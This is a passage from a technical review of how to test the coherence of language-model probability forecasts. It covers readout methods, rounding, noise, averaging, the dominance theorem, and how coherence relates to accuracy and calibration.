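First-token and stated probabilities have average errors in opposite directions. First-token errors affect most pairs, while stated probabilities are usually close to coherent but occasionally very incoherent. If Qwen states 0.95 for both a question and its negation, the gap is 0.9. Gaps of that size in the 57 pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 would account for most of the 0.122 average error. Qwen may have handled most negations correctly and sometimes answered the opposite question.

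A first-token probability also measures how likely the model is to write "yes", which is slightly different from a forecast. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance and has to answer in one word should answer "yes" every time, so a probability near 1 on "yes" would be compatible with a forecast of 0.7. This difference can't explain the 196 pairs in which Qwen leaned towards "no" both times, because one of the two statements must be at least 50% likely.

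The first word of a reply can also mislead when the question is negative. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models about short stories and used a fixed rule to interpret the "yes" or "no" that opened each reply. It then compared that interpretation with the meaning of the sentence that followed. The two disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. A tester who reads only the first word of replies to questions such as "Isn't it going to rain?" could record many contradictions that the full replies don't contain.

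These results make it hard to speak of a single probability that a model assigns to an event. If both of Qwen's readouts measure the same underlying belief, at least one of them distorts it, and the negation test can't show which. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, avoid the problem by using "belief" only for the predictions a model gives under a particular prompt and procedure. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) instead defines a model's reference belief as the average of the probabilities the model gives in five separate contexts. That average still contains any bias the five answers share.

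A violation is better evidence of faulty judgment if it persists when the readout changes. Qwen's bias towards "no" doesn't persist, so the evidence suggests that it comes more from the first-token readout than from how the model judges the texts.

### Rounding

When models state probabilities, they use only a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Qwen3.8-27B used only eight values across 960 stated probabilities, and 70% of those probabilities were 0.05 or 0.95.

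Rounding can hide incoherence in a negation pair. If a model rounded 0.07 and 0.97 to the nearest 0.05, it would report 0.05 and 0.95, which sum to exactly 1. Such rounding also adds almost no error to a coherent pair, since one number goes up by as much as the other goes down. Part of the advantage of Qwen's stated probabilities may therefore come from how often it gives 0.05 and 0.95.

In a partition, the rounding errors can add up. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, allows for this when checking the probabilities that a model gives to m options. If the model reports d decimal places, the total can miss 1 by up to

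m × ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Rounding each probability to two decimals can change their sum by up to 0.015 for three options and 0.75 for 150. Avoiding very small probabilities can distort the sum as much. If ten outsiders in an election each have a 1% chance, but the model never goes below 5%, their combined probability will be at least 0.4 too high.

Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places, which limits the error caused by the answer format, but a model can still give round numbers.

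### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3.8-27B answered without its reasoning mode, so neither 0.293 nor 0.122 measures how well it would do with reasoning on. A first-token readout is also awkward to combine with reasoning, because once the model has written out an argument, the next token mostly repeats the conclusion.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off. It tested whether the models' preferences stayed in strict order as a quantity in the choice changed. Reasoning raised the score of the smallest model, Nano, by 32.9 percentage points to 58.2%, while the much larger standard model scored 41.3% without reasoning. Models that were already more coherent gained less, and the gains didn't extend to every category or measure.

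Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used about 400 and 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer. Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so the paper also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that drew longer reasoning were neither more nor less coherent. Switching reasoning on may help even if lengthening it doesn't, but neither study used questions about real future events.

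### Estimating repeat noise

Jev's noise floor, the negation gap that repeat noise alone would produce, was 0.013, compared with an actual gap of 0.064. The researchers in *Beyond Calibration* estimated it from Jev's two answers to each question. Let s₀ and n₀ be the first answers to a question and its negation, and s₁ and n₁ the second answers. The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

|(s₀ + n₀) − (s₁ + n₁)| / √2

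A persistent error affects both sums equally, so subtracting one sum from the other removes it. What remains is the difference between two independent random errors, which is typically √2 times as large as one of them. For example, if the answers are 0.62 and 0.45 the first time and 0.60 and 0.46 the second, the sums are 1.07 and 1.06. Dividing their difference, 0.01, by √2 means the pair adds about 0.007 to the noise estimate, although its first sum is 0.07 away from 1.

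Random errors sometimes cancel persistent ones, so subtracting the noise floor from Jev's average gap would be a mistake. The squares of the two kinds of error add up on average, and noise accounts for roughly (0.013/0.064)², or 4%, of the squared gap. Accordingly, averaging Jev's two answers to each question reduced the gap only from 0.064 to 0.063.

Noise can matter even when repeated forecasts are highly correlated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and found that about 96% of the variance was between cases and 4% between repeats. If a set of probability forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.3 had the same split, the noise in each forecast would have a standard deviation of 0.06. That noise alone would produce an average negation gap of about 0.07, which is larger than Jev's whole gap.

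Setting a model's temperature to 0 also doesn't remove all noise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that tiny differences in computer arithmetic and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. Caching creates the opposite problem. If a provider stores a reply and sends it again when it receives an identical request, the model appears perfectly stable because it has answered only once.

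Changes in wording add noise of their own. *Latent Coherence* compares a model's direct forecast with the forecast implied by its answers about the parts, and calls the difference in log-odds the residual. If σ² is the variance of the residual across three wordings of the same item, the average of the three still contains σ²/3 of noise. The square of the persistent error is therefore

average of (mean residual over three wordings)² − σ²/3

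GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, which is about 6 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Their noise was also similar, at 0.53 and 0.50. But the estimated persistent error was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini, which suggests that asking again would help GLM more, though the 95% intervals (0 to 0.25 and 0.10 to 0.40) overlap too much to be sure. Each model answered each wording only once, so the study's "rewording noise" also includes ordinary repeat noise.

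### What averaging removes

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5 in one run, then 0.4 and 0.5 in the next. Each pair's sum is off from 1 by 0.1, but the averages across the two runs are 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent. If both runs had given 0.6 and 0.5, the gap would still be 0.1 after averaging. Comparing the gap before and after averaging therefore shows how much of the incoherence is random.

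Yuan and colleagues averaged the forecasts from ten runs of GPT-5.1 with search. If the runs are independent, averaging reduces the random part of the squared error to a tenth and leaves the persistent part unchanged. The last two rows of the table, which are not in the paper, use this to separate the two parts.

| Mean squared error | Negation pairs | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.047 | 0.224 |
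| Average of ten runs | 0.011 | 0.176 |
| Reduction | 76% | 21% |
| Implied random part | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Implied persistent part | 0.007 | 0.171 |

Random error is nearly the same size for negation pairs and partitions. Partitions did much worse because their persistent error is about 24 times as large. Random error therefore makes up about 85% of the negation error and 24% of the partition error. Endless averaging would reduce the typical miss from 0.22 to about 0.08 for negation pairs, but only from 0.47 to 0.41 for partitions, a difference that can't be seen in the 42% reduction in the combined score.

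The small persistent error on negation pairs doesn't mean that the individual forecasts are unbiased, since a bias towards 0.5 cancels within a pair.

Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs of gpt-oss-120b, but this reduced the guaranteed profit only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Caching is an unlikely explanation for the identical answers, since the researchers sent a different random seed with each run. Almost all of the incoherence was therefore systematic, at least for that prompt.

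A model can make a systematic error for reasons other than poor judgment. Irrelevant notes about coffee or a phone battery made the same model's forecasts less coherent, so an error that repeats exactly under one prompt can change under another. GPT-5.1's persistent error could also come partly from its searches, if the wording of a question led to the same one-sided articles each time.

### Asking related questions together

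Andrews and Sarkar also asked gpt-oss-120b for the probabilities of several events in one request, listed in random order. When the list contained all 14 events, the guaranteed profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Pairing each event with its complement also reduced the profit, but by less. Other pairs, mostly of events that overlap without one containing the other, increased it. Grouping therefore helped only when the listed events had a simple logical relation that the model could use.

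The 14 answers may not express a coherent view. The four bins must sum to 1, so the model only has to choose three numbers and can calculate the other eleven by adding and subtracting. A near-perfect score shows that the model recognised the relations and did the arithmetic correctly, but the three numbers it started from could be arbitrary.

Lei and Cooper gave six models two points on an unknown curve and asked for its value at other positions, either in separate requests or all at once. When the models answered all at once, each value built on the ones before it. The resulting curves were more consistent internally but less faithful to the two known points, and they could differ from one run to the next. This shows that more consistent answers can fit the evidence less well, though the same may not hold for a reasoning model's probabilities, because the task was to predict numbers without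 written reasoning.

A tester could check for this by having the model forecast the 14 events twice, in different orders, and then scoring the coherence of a mixed list that takes some events' forecasts from the first run and the rest from the second. If the model's forecasts are stable, the mixed list should be about as coherent as either original. If the forecasts in each original list are consistent only with the first few in that list, the mixed list will contain contradictions.

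Someone who needs probabilities for all 14 events can ask for them together, and arithmetic is a good way to make them coherent. But the model's ability to handle the full list doesn't help a user who asks only one question.

A model may not relate questions to each other even when they are sent together. When Jev received all ten questions about an item in one request, its answers shifted by 0.0116 on average, compared with 0.0118 when the researchers repeated a question.

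Unlike a list, a multiple-choice question can force the probabilities to sum to 1. Jev's probabilities always summed to 1 when the question was "Which label applies?", but its separate yes-or-no answers for the same three labels summed to 1.14. The two formats gave probabilities for the same label that differed by 0.09 on average, and rescaling the yes-or-no answers to sum to 1 didn't bring them closer.

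Joy found a similar problem with 2,500 short texts, including customer requests. In one question Jev chose among broad categories, and in another among the specific labels within them. The probabilities in each answer summed to 1, but when Joy added up the label probabilities within each category, the totals did not match the probabilities Jev had given the categories directly. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 35% of the probability would have had to move to a different category to make them agree. Joy cautions that we would need further evidence to draw conclusions about a model's internal beliefs from such mismatches, partly because the questions also differ in their instructions and options.

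### Adding information and instructions

Andrews and Sarkar tested four additions to their basic prompt, still asking about one event per session.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| How many of the 60 past returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| The company's name | Higher |
| The company's name and a news headline about it | Much higher |
| A forecasting procedure | Much higher |

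The counts contained no new information, since the model could have worked them out from the returns in the prompt. They may have helped by preventing counting errors. In the Dutch book described earlier, the forecasts for two bins and for the two combined were 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, or 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted past returns and reached 49 for the combined bins in one session, when its counts from the other two sessions add up to 47. But the researchers chose this single example because it was particularly incoherent, so counting errors may explain only part of the average.

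The procedure required the model to count the returns in each bin, use the proportions as starting estimates, and then apply its own judgment. The first two steps give coherent forecasts if the counts are right. The third lets the model make a new adjustment in every session, and nothing ensures that an increase in one bin's estimate in one session is offset by a decrease in another bin's estimate in a different session.

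A headline could cause the same problem. A model given good news might raise the probability of a large gain but leave the probability of a loss unchanged when asked about each separately. The published studies don't test this explanation against the simpler one that longer prompts distract the model.

Real forecasting questions almost always involve names and news, so a model's score on anonymous returns probably understates its incoherence in ordinary use. The added incoherence is not a reason to withhold the news, though, because the news may make the forecasts more accurate.

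### What a sound test reports

A reader can separate a model's errors from those of the procedure only if the tester publishes enough detail about both. A sound test reports:

- the full prompt, the model version, the date, and the temperature and reasoning settings
- whether the probabilities are first-token or stated, with a second readout for comparison if the model allows it
- how many decimal places the prompt requests and how many different values the model actually uses
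- a noise floor from identical questions in fresh sessions, without cached replies
- the difference between neutral paraphrases, measured on the same scale as the violations
- the average sum of each negation pair or partition as well as the average gap
- scores for single runs and for averaged forecasts
- scores for separate sessions, with any results from grouped questions listed apart from them

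The cost of these controls depends on the model. All 3,360 calls to Jev cost less than eight cents, so repeating every question was easy. In *Latent Coherence*, 1,590 prompts to Grok 4.7 cost about $70. That study used three wordings for only some of its items, which is one reason its estimates of persistent error are so uncertain.

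## Whether incoherent forecasters are less accurate

The laws of probability guarantee only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. A stronger link could take several forms. Models that often give contradictory forecasts might have worse Brier scores than other models. A single model might give contradictory forecasts mainly on the questions it gets wrong. Contradictions might also be more common on harder kinds of question. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

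### The dominance theorem

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved that any incoherent set of forecasts is dominated by some coherent set, meaning that the coherent set gets a better total score whatever happens. No set dominates a coherent one. De Finetti had studied this for the Brier score, and the 2007 proof covers every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

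Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

| Sum of squared errors | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Improvement | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The improvement is the same in both columns because of Pythagoras' theorem. If each pair of forecasts is a point in a square, the coherent pairs form a diagonal line whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The shortest path from (0.7, 0.5) to the line meets it at a right angle at (0.6, 0.4). The squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either end is therefore the squared distance from (0.6, 0.4) to that end plus 0.02, the squared length of the path. For a negation pair whose sum differs from 1 by m, the improvement is m²/2.

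The guarantee covers only the total squared error. If the event happens, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while that of the second falls from 0.25 to 0.16. In that case, the incoherent 0.7 would have been more accurate on the original question.

The theorem also doesn't identify a single coherent replacement. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to a second event that the first implies. The events could be a candidate winning by at least 5 points and the candidate winning at all. The table compares the total squared error of these forecasts with that of two coherent alternatives. The first is the nearest coherent pair, and the second comes from the paper.

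| Outcome | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.60 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5 points | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Wins by less | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Loses | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both alternatives score better than the incoherent forecasts in every row, but neither scores better than the other in every row. The theorem isn't enough to choose between them; that takes knowledge of politics. The nearest pair improves the total by at least 0.08, which is the squared distance between that pair and the original forecasts, and by much more if the candidate wins narrowly.

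The proof assumes that the total score is a sum of separate scores for each question. Later proofs dropped that assumption, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) looks for the weakest condition under which the result still holds.

The guaranteed improvement can be small for a real forecaster. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with search had a mean squared negation error of 0.047, so making each pair coherent would lower its average squared error by 0.047/4, or about 0.012 per forecast. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements, an average of 0.164. Replacing each pair with the nearest coherent one would bring both scores to about 0.152. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, only the forecasts on the complements would improve on average.

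GPT-5.1 was clearly less accurate on the complements than on the original questions, even though a question and its complement resolve on the same facts.

The theorem compares incoherent forecasts with a corrected version of the same forecasts, not with forecasts from other people or models. If an event happens, incoherent forecasts of 0.9 for the event and 0.2 for its negation have a total squared error of 0.05, while coherent forecasts of 0.5 for each have a total of 0.50. Finding out whether more coherent models are usually more accurate requires scoring their forecasts.

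### Correlations across models

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's average violation on each check with its Brier score on the base questions. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between the two measures, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

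| Check | Log-market, forecasting sites | Log-market, news | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
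| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Cond, the product-rule check, has the highest log-market correlation on the forecasting sites and the second highest on the news questions, just behind its three-event version. The negation check tracks accuracy fairly well on the forecasting sites, but on the news questions, models with fewer negation errors were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

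Each correlation uses at most 15 data points, from eight models, most of them tested under two prompts, and two points from the same model are not independent. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.88, and one of −0.36 would have an interval from about −0.77 to 0.27. The aggregate correlations are therefore very imprecise, and the negative result for Negation could be chance. The 0.92 for Cond would have an interval from about 0.73 to 0.98. Picking the highest of ten correlations exaggerates its true value, though Cond and CondCond had high correlations on both sets of questions.

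The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B when it gave only a number. Models this inaccurate tend to be incoherent too, so including them would have made the correlations look stronger. Because they were excluded, the result applies only to forecasters that do better than answering 0.5 every time.

General ability may account for both accuracy and coherence. A more capable model may know more about the world and also be better at keeping its numbers consistent, without either skill producing the other. The team therefore also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions, not much lower than the aggregate coherence correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. There were too few forecasters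 for these differences to mean much.

The Cond result is harder to explain this way. If general knowledge, as MMLU measures it, were the only link between coherence and accuracy, their correlation would equal the correlation of coherence with knowledge multiplied by the correlation of knowledge with accuracy. That product could be no higher than 0.55 on the forecasting sites, but the correlation for Cond was 0.92. Some other ability must be involved, unless the figures are badly off by chance. It may still be a general ability that MMLU measures poorly, such as careful reasoning.

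Negation may correlate less with accuracy than Cond does because a model can score well on Negation just by being cautious. Suppose a model moves every forecast halfway towards 0.5. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2 for a negation pair become 0.7 and 0.35, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 although the model has learned nothing. The same shift can break the product rule, which Cond tests. Coherent forecasts of 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B given A and 0.24 for both become 0.4, 0.65 and 0.37, but the product of the first two is now only 0.26. A cautious, uninformative model can therefore score well on Negation but not on Cond. This can't be the full explanation, because And also has fairly high correlations, and forecasts that satisfy its rule still satisfy it after the shift.

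The correlation also depends on the choice of score. For ExpEvidence on the forecasting sites, the same answers give a correlation of 0.20 with the log-market score and 0.77 with the frequentist score. Answers close to 0 or 1 weigh heavily in the log-market score, so a few of them may be obscuring the relation.

Brier scores on past questions are an imperfect measure of skill too. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one whose training text ends later. They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A model can be consistent and still wrong if it repeats the same falsehood however the question is worded.

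### Fifteen newer models on share returns

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on forecasts of next-day share returns and found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score. A rank correlation uses only each model's rank on the two measures, and with 15 models, 0.91 means that those ranks typically differ by a little under two places.

The models differed far more in incoherence than in accuracy. The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores. A tester with limited data could therefore rank these models much more reliably by coherence than by accuracy.

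The Brier scores fall in a narrow range largely because next-day returns are nearly unpredictable. A forecaster who ignored the share's history and assumed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 over the 14 events, if returns followed that distribution. The models' scores ranged from slightly better than this to slightly worse. On such questions, a model is accurate mostly by giving sensible base rates every time, which also makes it coherent. The correlation could be much weaker on questions about elections or wars, where knowledge of the particular case matters more.

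Part of the correlation also follows from the dominance theorem. A profit of 0.199 means that every coherent set differs from the model's forecasts by at least 0.199 on some event. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set would therefore lower the total squared error by at least 0.04, or 0.003 per forecast. If all 14 forecasts differed from that set by 0.199, the guaranteed reduction would be 0.04 per forecast, twice the range of Brier scores among the models. Incoherence alone may account for much of the worst models' disadvantage. It can't explain the order of the better ones, because at a profit of 0.02 the guaranteed reduction would be no more than about 0.0004 per forecast.

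Some of the models may have been trained on text that included the outcomes. The returns date from late 2025, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that several models' training text extends past that period. Forecasts copied from memorized outcomes are perfectly coherent and accurate, so memorization would create the correlation they found.

The scores suggest that the models knew few, if any, of the outcomes. A model that scored 0.205 on the questions whose outcomes it didn't know would have to know about 4% of all the outcomes to score 0.197 overall. The prompts gave the dates but not the companies' names, which makes recall difficult. The most coherent model, gpt-oss-120b, came out before the first date in the sample, so it could not have known any outcomes. However, an advantage of 0.008 is more than two fifths of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores, so even a little recall could change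 the ranking.

The 15 models aren't independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic made five each, and models from one company probably share training methods. All the models also forecast the same 100 stock-days. If those stock-days happened to suit models with a certain tendency, such as giving more weight to large movements, those models would all have scored well.

In both studies, less coherent models tended to be less accurate, and the newer study found a stronger correlation among more recent models. These results support using coherence as a rough guide when choosing between models, but they don't show that a particular forecast is wrong.

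### Finding the questions a model gets wrong

Even if coherent models are more accurate overall, a model may contradict itself as often on the questions it forecasts well as on those it forecasts badly. Testing this requires measuring coherence and accuracy for each question.

*Latent Coherence* can compare a model's incoherence with its error because the true probability in each of its problems can be calculated. In some problems, the model judges a claim from the past reliability of several news sources. The table compares two gaps in log-odds. The residual is the gap between the model's direct answer and the one implied by its answers about the parts of the problem. The error is the gap between the direct answer and the true probability.

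| Model | Rank correlation of residual and error | Average error, residual up to 0.1 | Average error, residual above 0.5 | Cases above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
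| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

In every model, answers with large residuals were less accurate. Gemini's average error rose from 0.41 to 1.68. If the true probability is 0.5, errors of those sizes would correspond to answers of about 0.60 and 0.84.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, as the paper acknowledges. If the direct answer is 0.60 and the parts imply 0.45, at least one of them must be off by 0.075 or more. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the correlation. If the direct and implied answers had independent, normally distributed errors of the same average size, the sizes of the residual and the direct error would have a correlation of about 0.45, and the observed values of 0.40 to 0.62 are not much higher. A large residual is a useful warning, but perhaps no more useful than a disagreement between any two independent attempts at the same problem.

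The correlation also mixes different kinds of problem. Gemini's average residual was 0.64 on a group of problems with verbal descriptions and claims with several linked parts, and 0.075 on a simpler group. If harder groups produce both larger residuals and larger errors, pooling all the groups creates a correlation even if the residual doesn't predict error within any one group.

When a model's direct answer contradicts the answer implied by the parts, either one may be more accurate. In Gemini's incoherent cases, the implied answer had the smaller average error (1.25 against 1.68) and was closer to the truth 64% of the time. The direct answer had the smaller average error for Haiku (0.89 against 1.41) and DeepSeek (0.75 against 1.09). DeepSeek's problems came mostly from misjudging how likely the hidden facts were to begin with.

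Joy found an even sharper contrast when two systems, Jev and a small open model called Laya, sorted customer requests into 150 specific labels. Each system chose a label directly, and Joy also rebuilt its choices from its probabilities for broad categories and for the labels within each category. Both systems were incoherent, but rebuilding the choices cut Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Rebuilding also lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on two other sets of texts.

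Neither study used real forecasts. With real forecasts, testers know the outcome but not the true probability, which makes the test much harder. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A perfect forecast of 0.7 gets a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, an average of 0.21. A poor forecast of 0.5 always gets 0.25. The better forecast's average error is only 0.04 lower, but its error on a single question differs by 0.40 depending on the outcome. To see a difference of 0.04, a tester would need at least a hundred or so questions with coherent forecasts and about as many with incoherent ones.

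The tester would also have to compare coherent and incoherent answers given with the same confidence, because less confident forecasts have higher expected squared error even when they are well calibrated. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while one of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. In *Beyond Calibration*, Jev's negation gaps were largest on the answers nearest the middle of the scale. If a forecaster behaves like Jev, incoherence and squared error will be correlated simply because both are higher on uncertain questions, and users would learn little from the negation check that they couldn't learn from the forecast itself. Qwen's first-token answers had equally large gaps at every level of confidence, so for a system like that an incoherence flag would at least be new information.

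Random noise in forecasts links incoherence and error more directly. If noise with variance v affects every forecast, it adds v to the expected Brier score and 2v to the squared negation error. About 0.040 of GPT-5.1's squared negation error came from noise, which implies that noise accounted for roughly 0.02 of its average squared error of 0.164 on the originals and complements. A tester could therefore expect incoherence to identify the questions on which a model's answers are unstable, although asking the same question several times would also identify them.

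### Whether incoherence marks harder kinds of question

GPT-5.1's results on two kinds of question suggest that a tester can't rely on coherence to find where a forecaster is weak, because harder topics don't necessarily produce more contradictions. The table lists its errors on market and dataset questions, as Yuan and colleagues measured them, beside its Brier scores.

| GPT-5.1 with search | Market questions | Dataset questions |
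|---|---|---|
| Mean squared negation error | 0.077 | 0.016 |
| Mean squared partition error | 0.120 | 0.328 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.158 |

GPT-5.1's negation error was almost five times as high on market questions, yet its Brier score on them was slightly better. Anyone who used negation pairs to find its weaker subject would have picked the wrong one. The partition error was lower on market questions, so it happened to rank the subjects in the same order as the Brier score.

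With only two kinds of question, that agreement could easily be a coincidence. The difference in Brier scores is also small. If the squared errors of individual questions have a standard deviation of around 0.2, the average over 243 market questions has a standard error of about 0.013, as large as the difference itself.

Brier scores are also a poor way to compare difficulty across subjects, because they depend on how predictable the events are. Market questions often ask about unlikely events, and a forecaster can get an excellent score on a set of them by answering 0.03 every time. Whether a share price will rise by next week may be close to a coin flip for everyone. A better measure would compare the forecaster with a strong reference, such as the market price, on the same questions.

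Coherence scores have a similar problem. A partition with more alternatives tends to have a larger error, and a negation pair with long rules is harder to read, so differences between subjects may reflect how the questions were built. Paleka and colleagues' results also suggest that a check's usefulness varies by subject. For the same forecasters, the Negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on questions from the forecasting sites and −0.36 on the news questions.

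### Coherence as a sign of skill in people

Coherence can also help combine human forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues studied coherence-weighted averaging, which gives more weight to more coherent forecasters when averaging a group's forecasts.

Giving coherent people extra weight improves the average forecast only if they are more accurate than the rest. Otherwise it makes the average worse, because the average then relies on fewer people.

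The weights should not come from negation pairs alone, because people who answer 0.5 to mean "I have no idea" would then count as highly coherent. Adding partitions would reduce the influence of these people, who have no information to offer. The same applies to a language model that keeps its probabilities close to 0.5.

It's less clear that coherence has the same causes in people and models. A person may be incoherent through haste or boredom, which would make all of their answers worse, so a few checks could show how careful they were. A language model doesn't get bored, but its coherence can change greatly with the prompt. Asking gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events at once made its forecasts almost perfectly coherent, possibly through arithmetic alone. A weight based on those answers would reflect the question's format rather than the model's skill.

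### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is a more familiar test of a forecaster's probabilities than coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. Unlike a coherence test, a calibration test requires knowing the outcomes.

A forecaster can be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a tester asks whether each will win and whether each will not. Three of the six statements must be true, so a forecaster who answers 0.5 to all six is perfectly calibrated. But the probabilities of the three candidates winning sum to 1.5, when they should sum to 1. A forecaster can also be coherent but not calibrated, for example by being certain of the wrong winner.

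Some contradictions prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated. If a model gives 0.6 to both questions in every negation pair, exactly half of the events it rates at 0.6 will happen. Similarly, Jev's average of 0.380 for a single label in *Beyond Calibration* must be too high, whichever labels are correct.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration alone is not enough. They object that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting its overall accuracy. If it answers 60% of questions correctly and always reports 60% confidence, it has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also object that calibration depends on the mix of questions. A model that is calibrated over a whole test can be far too confident on one topic and too cautious on another.

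They tested this on factual questions with one of Alibaba's Qwen reasoning models, and measured its confidence in three ways:

- the probability that the model states for its own answer
- the weight it puts on "true" when asked whether the answer is true
- the share of 16 separate answers that agree.

The share of agreeing answers was the best calibrated measure of confidence, with a calibration error of 0.251, compared with 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two measures. It was also the best at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, it gave the correct answer higher confidence about 83% of the time, compared with 56% and 60% for the other two.

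Yet by this measure, the model became less confident on 31% of two-step questions when the prompt supplied the answer to the first step. For example, if a question asks for the birthplace of a film's director, the prompt might name the director. The model should then be at least as confident as before, because only the second step remains.

The other measures had lower violation rates on this rule, as low as 4.9%, only because the model was nearly always close to 100% confident, which left little room for one probability to be much higher than another. The model was nearly certain of several mutually exclusive answers to the same question. Its confidence across those answers should have added up to 1, but the totals were off by an average of 5.1 for the stated probabilities and 4.1 for the weight on "true".

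Noise probably explains some of the 31%. With 16 answers, a share near one half has a standard deviation of about 0.125, so two questions with the same underlying confidence will often appear in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of agreeing answers might not reflect what the model believes, in which case the violations would come from a fault in the measure rather than in the model's judgment.

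They conclude that common ways of improving calibration leave the contradictions in place, but their results are mixed. In a smaller comparison with 200 questions per task, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human preferences had a lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its violations of the product rule were 15% worse. Telling the smaller Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average product-rule violation from 0.244 to 0.144. The same instruction hardly changed how much its confidence depended on wording (0.498 before and 0.488 after).

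Calibration and coherence can therefore improve together, or one can improve without the other, depending on what changed. Joy also found that a model's answers can become more accurate while its confidence becomes less reliable. On a set of requests to a voice assistant, rebuilding Laya's choices through broad categories raised its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points but increased its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124.

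## Whether making forecasts coherent makes them better

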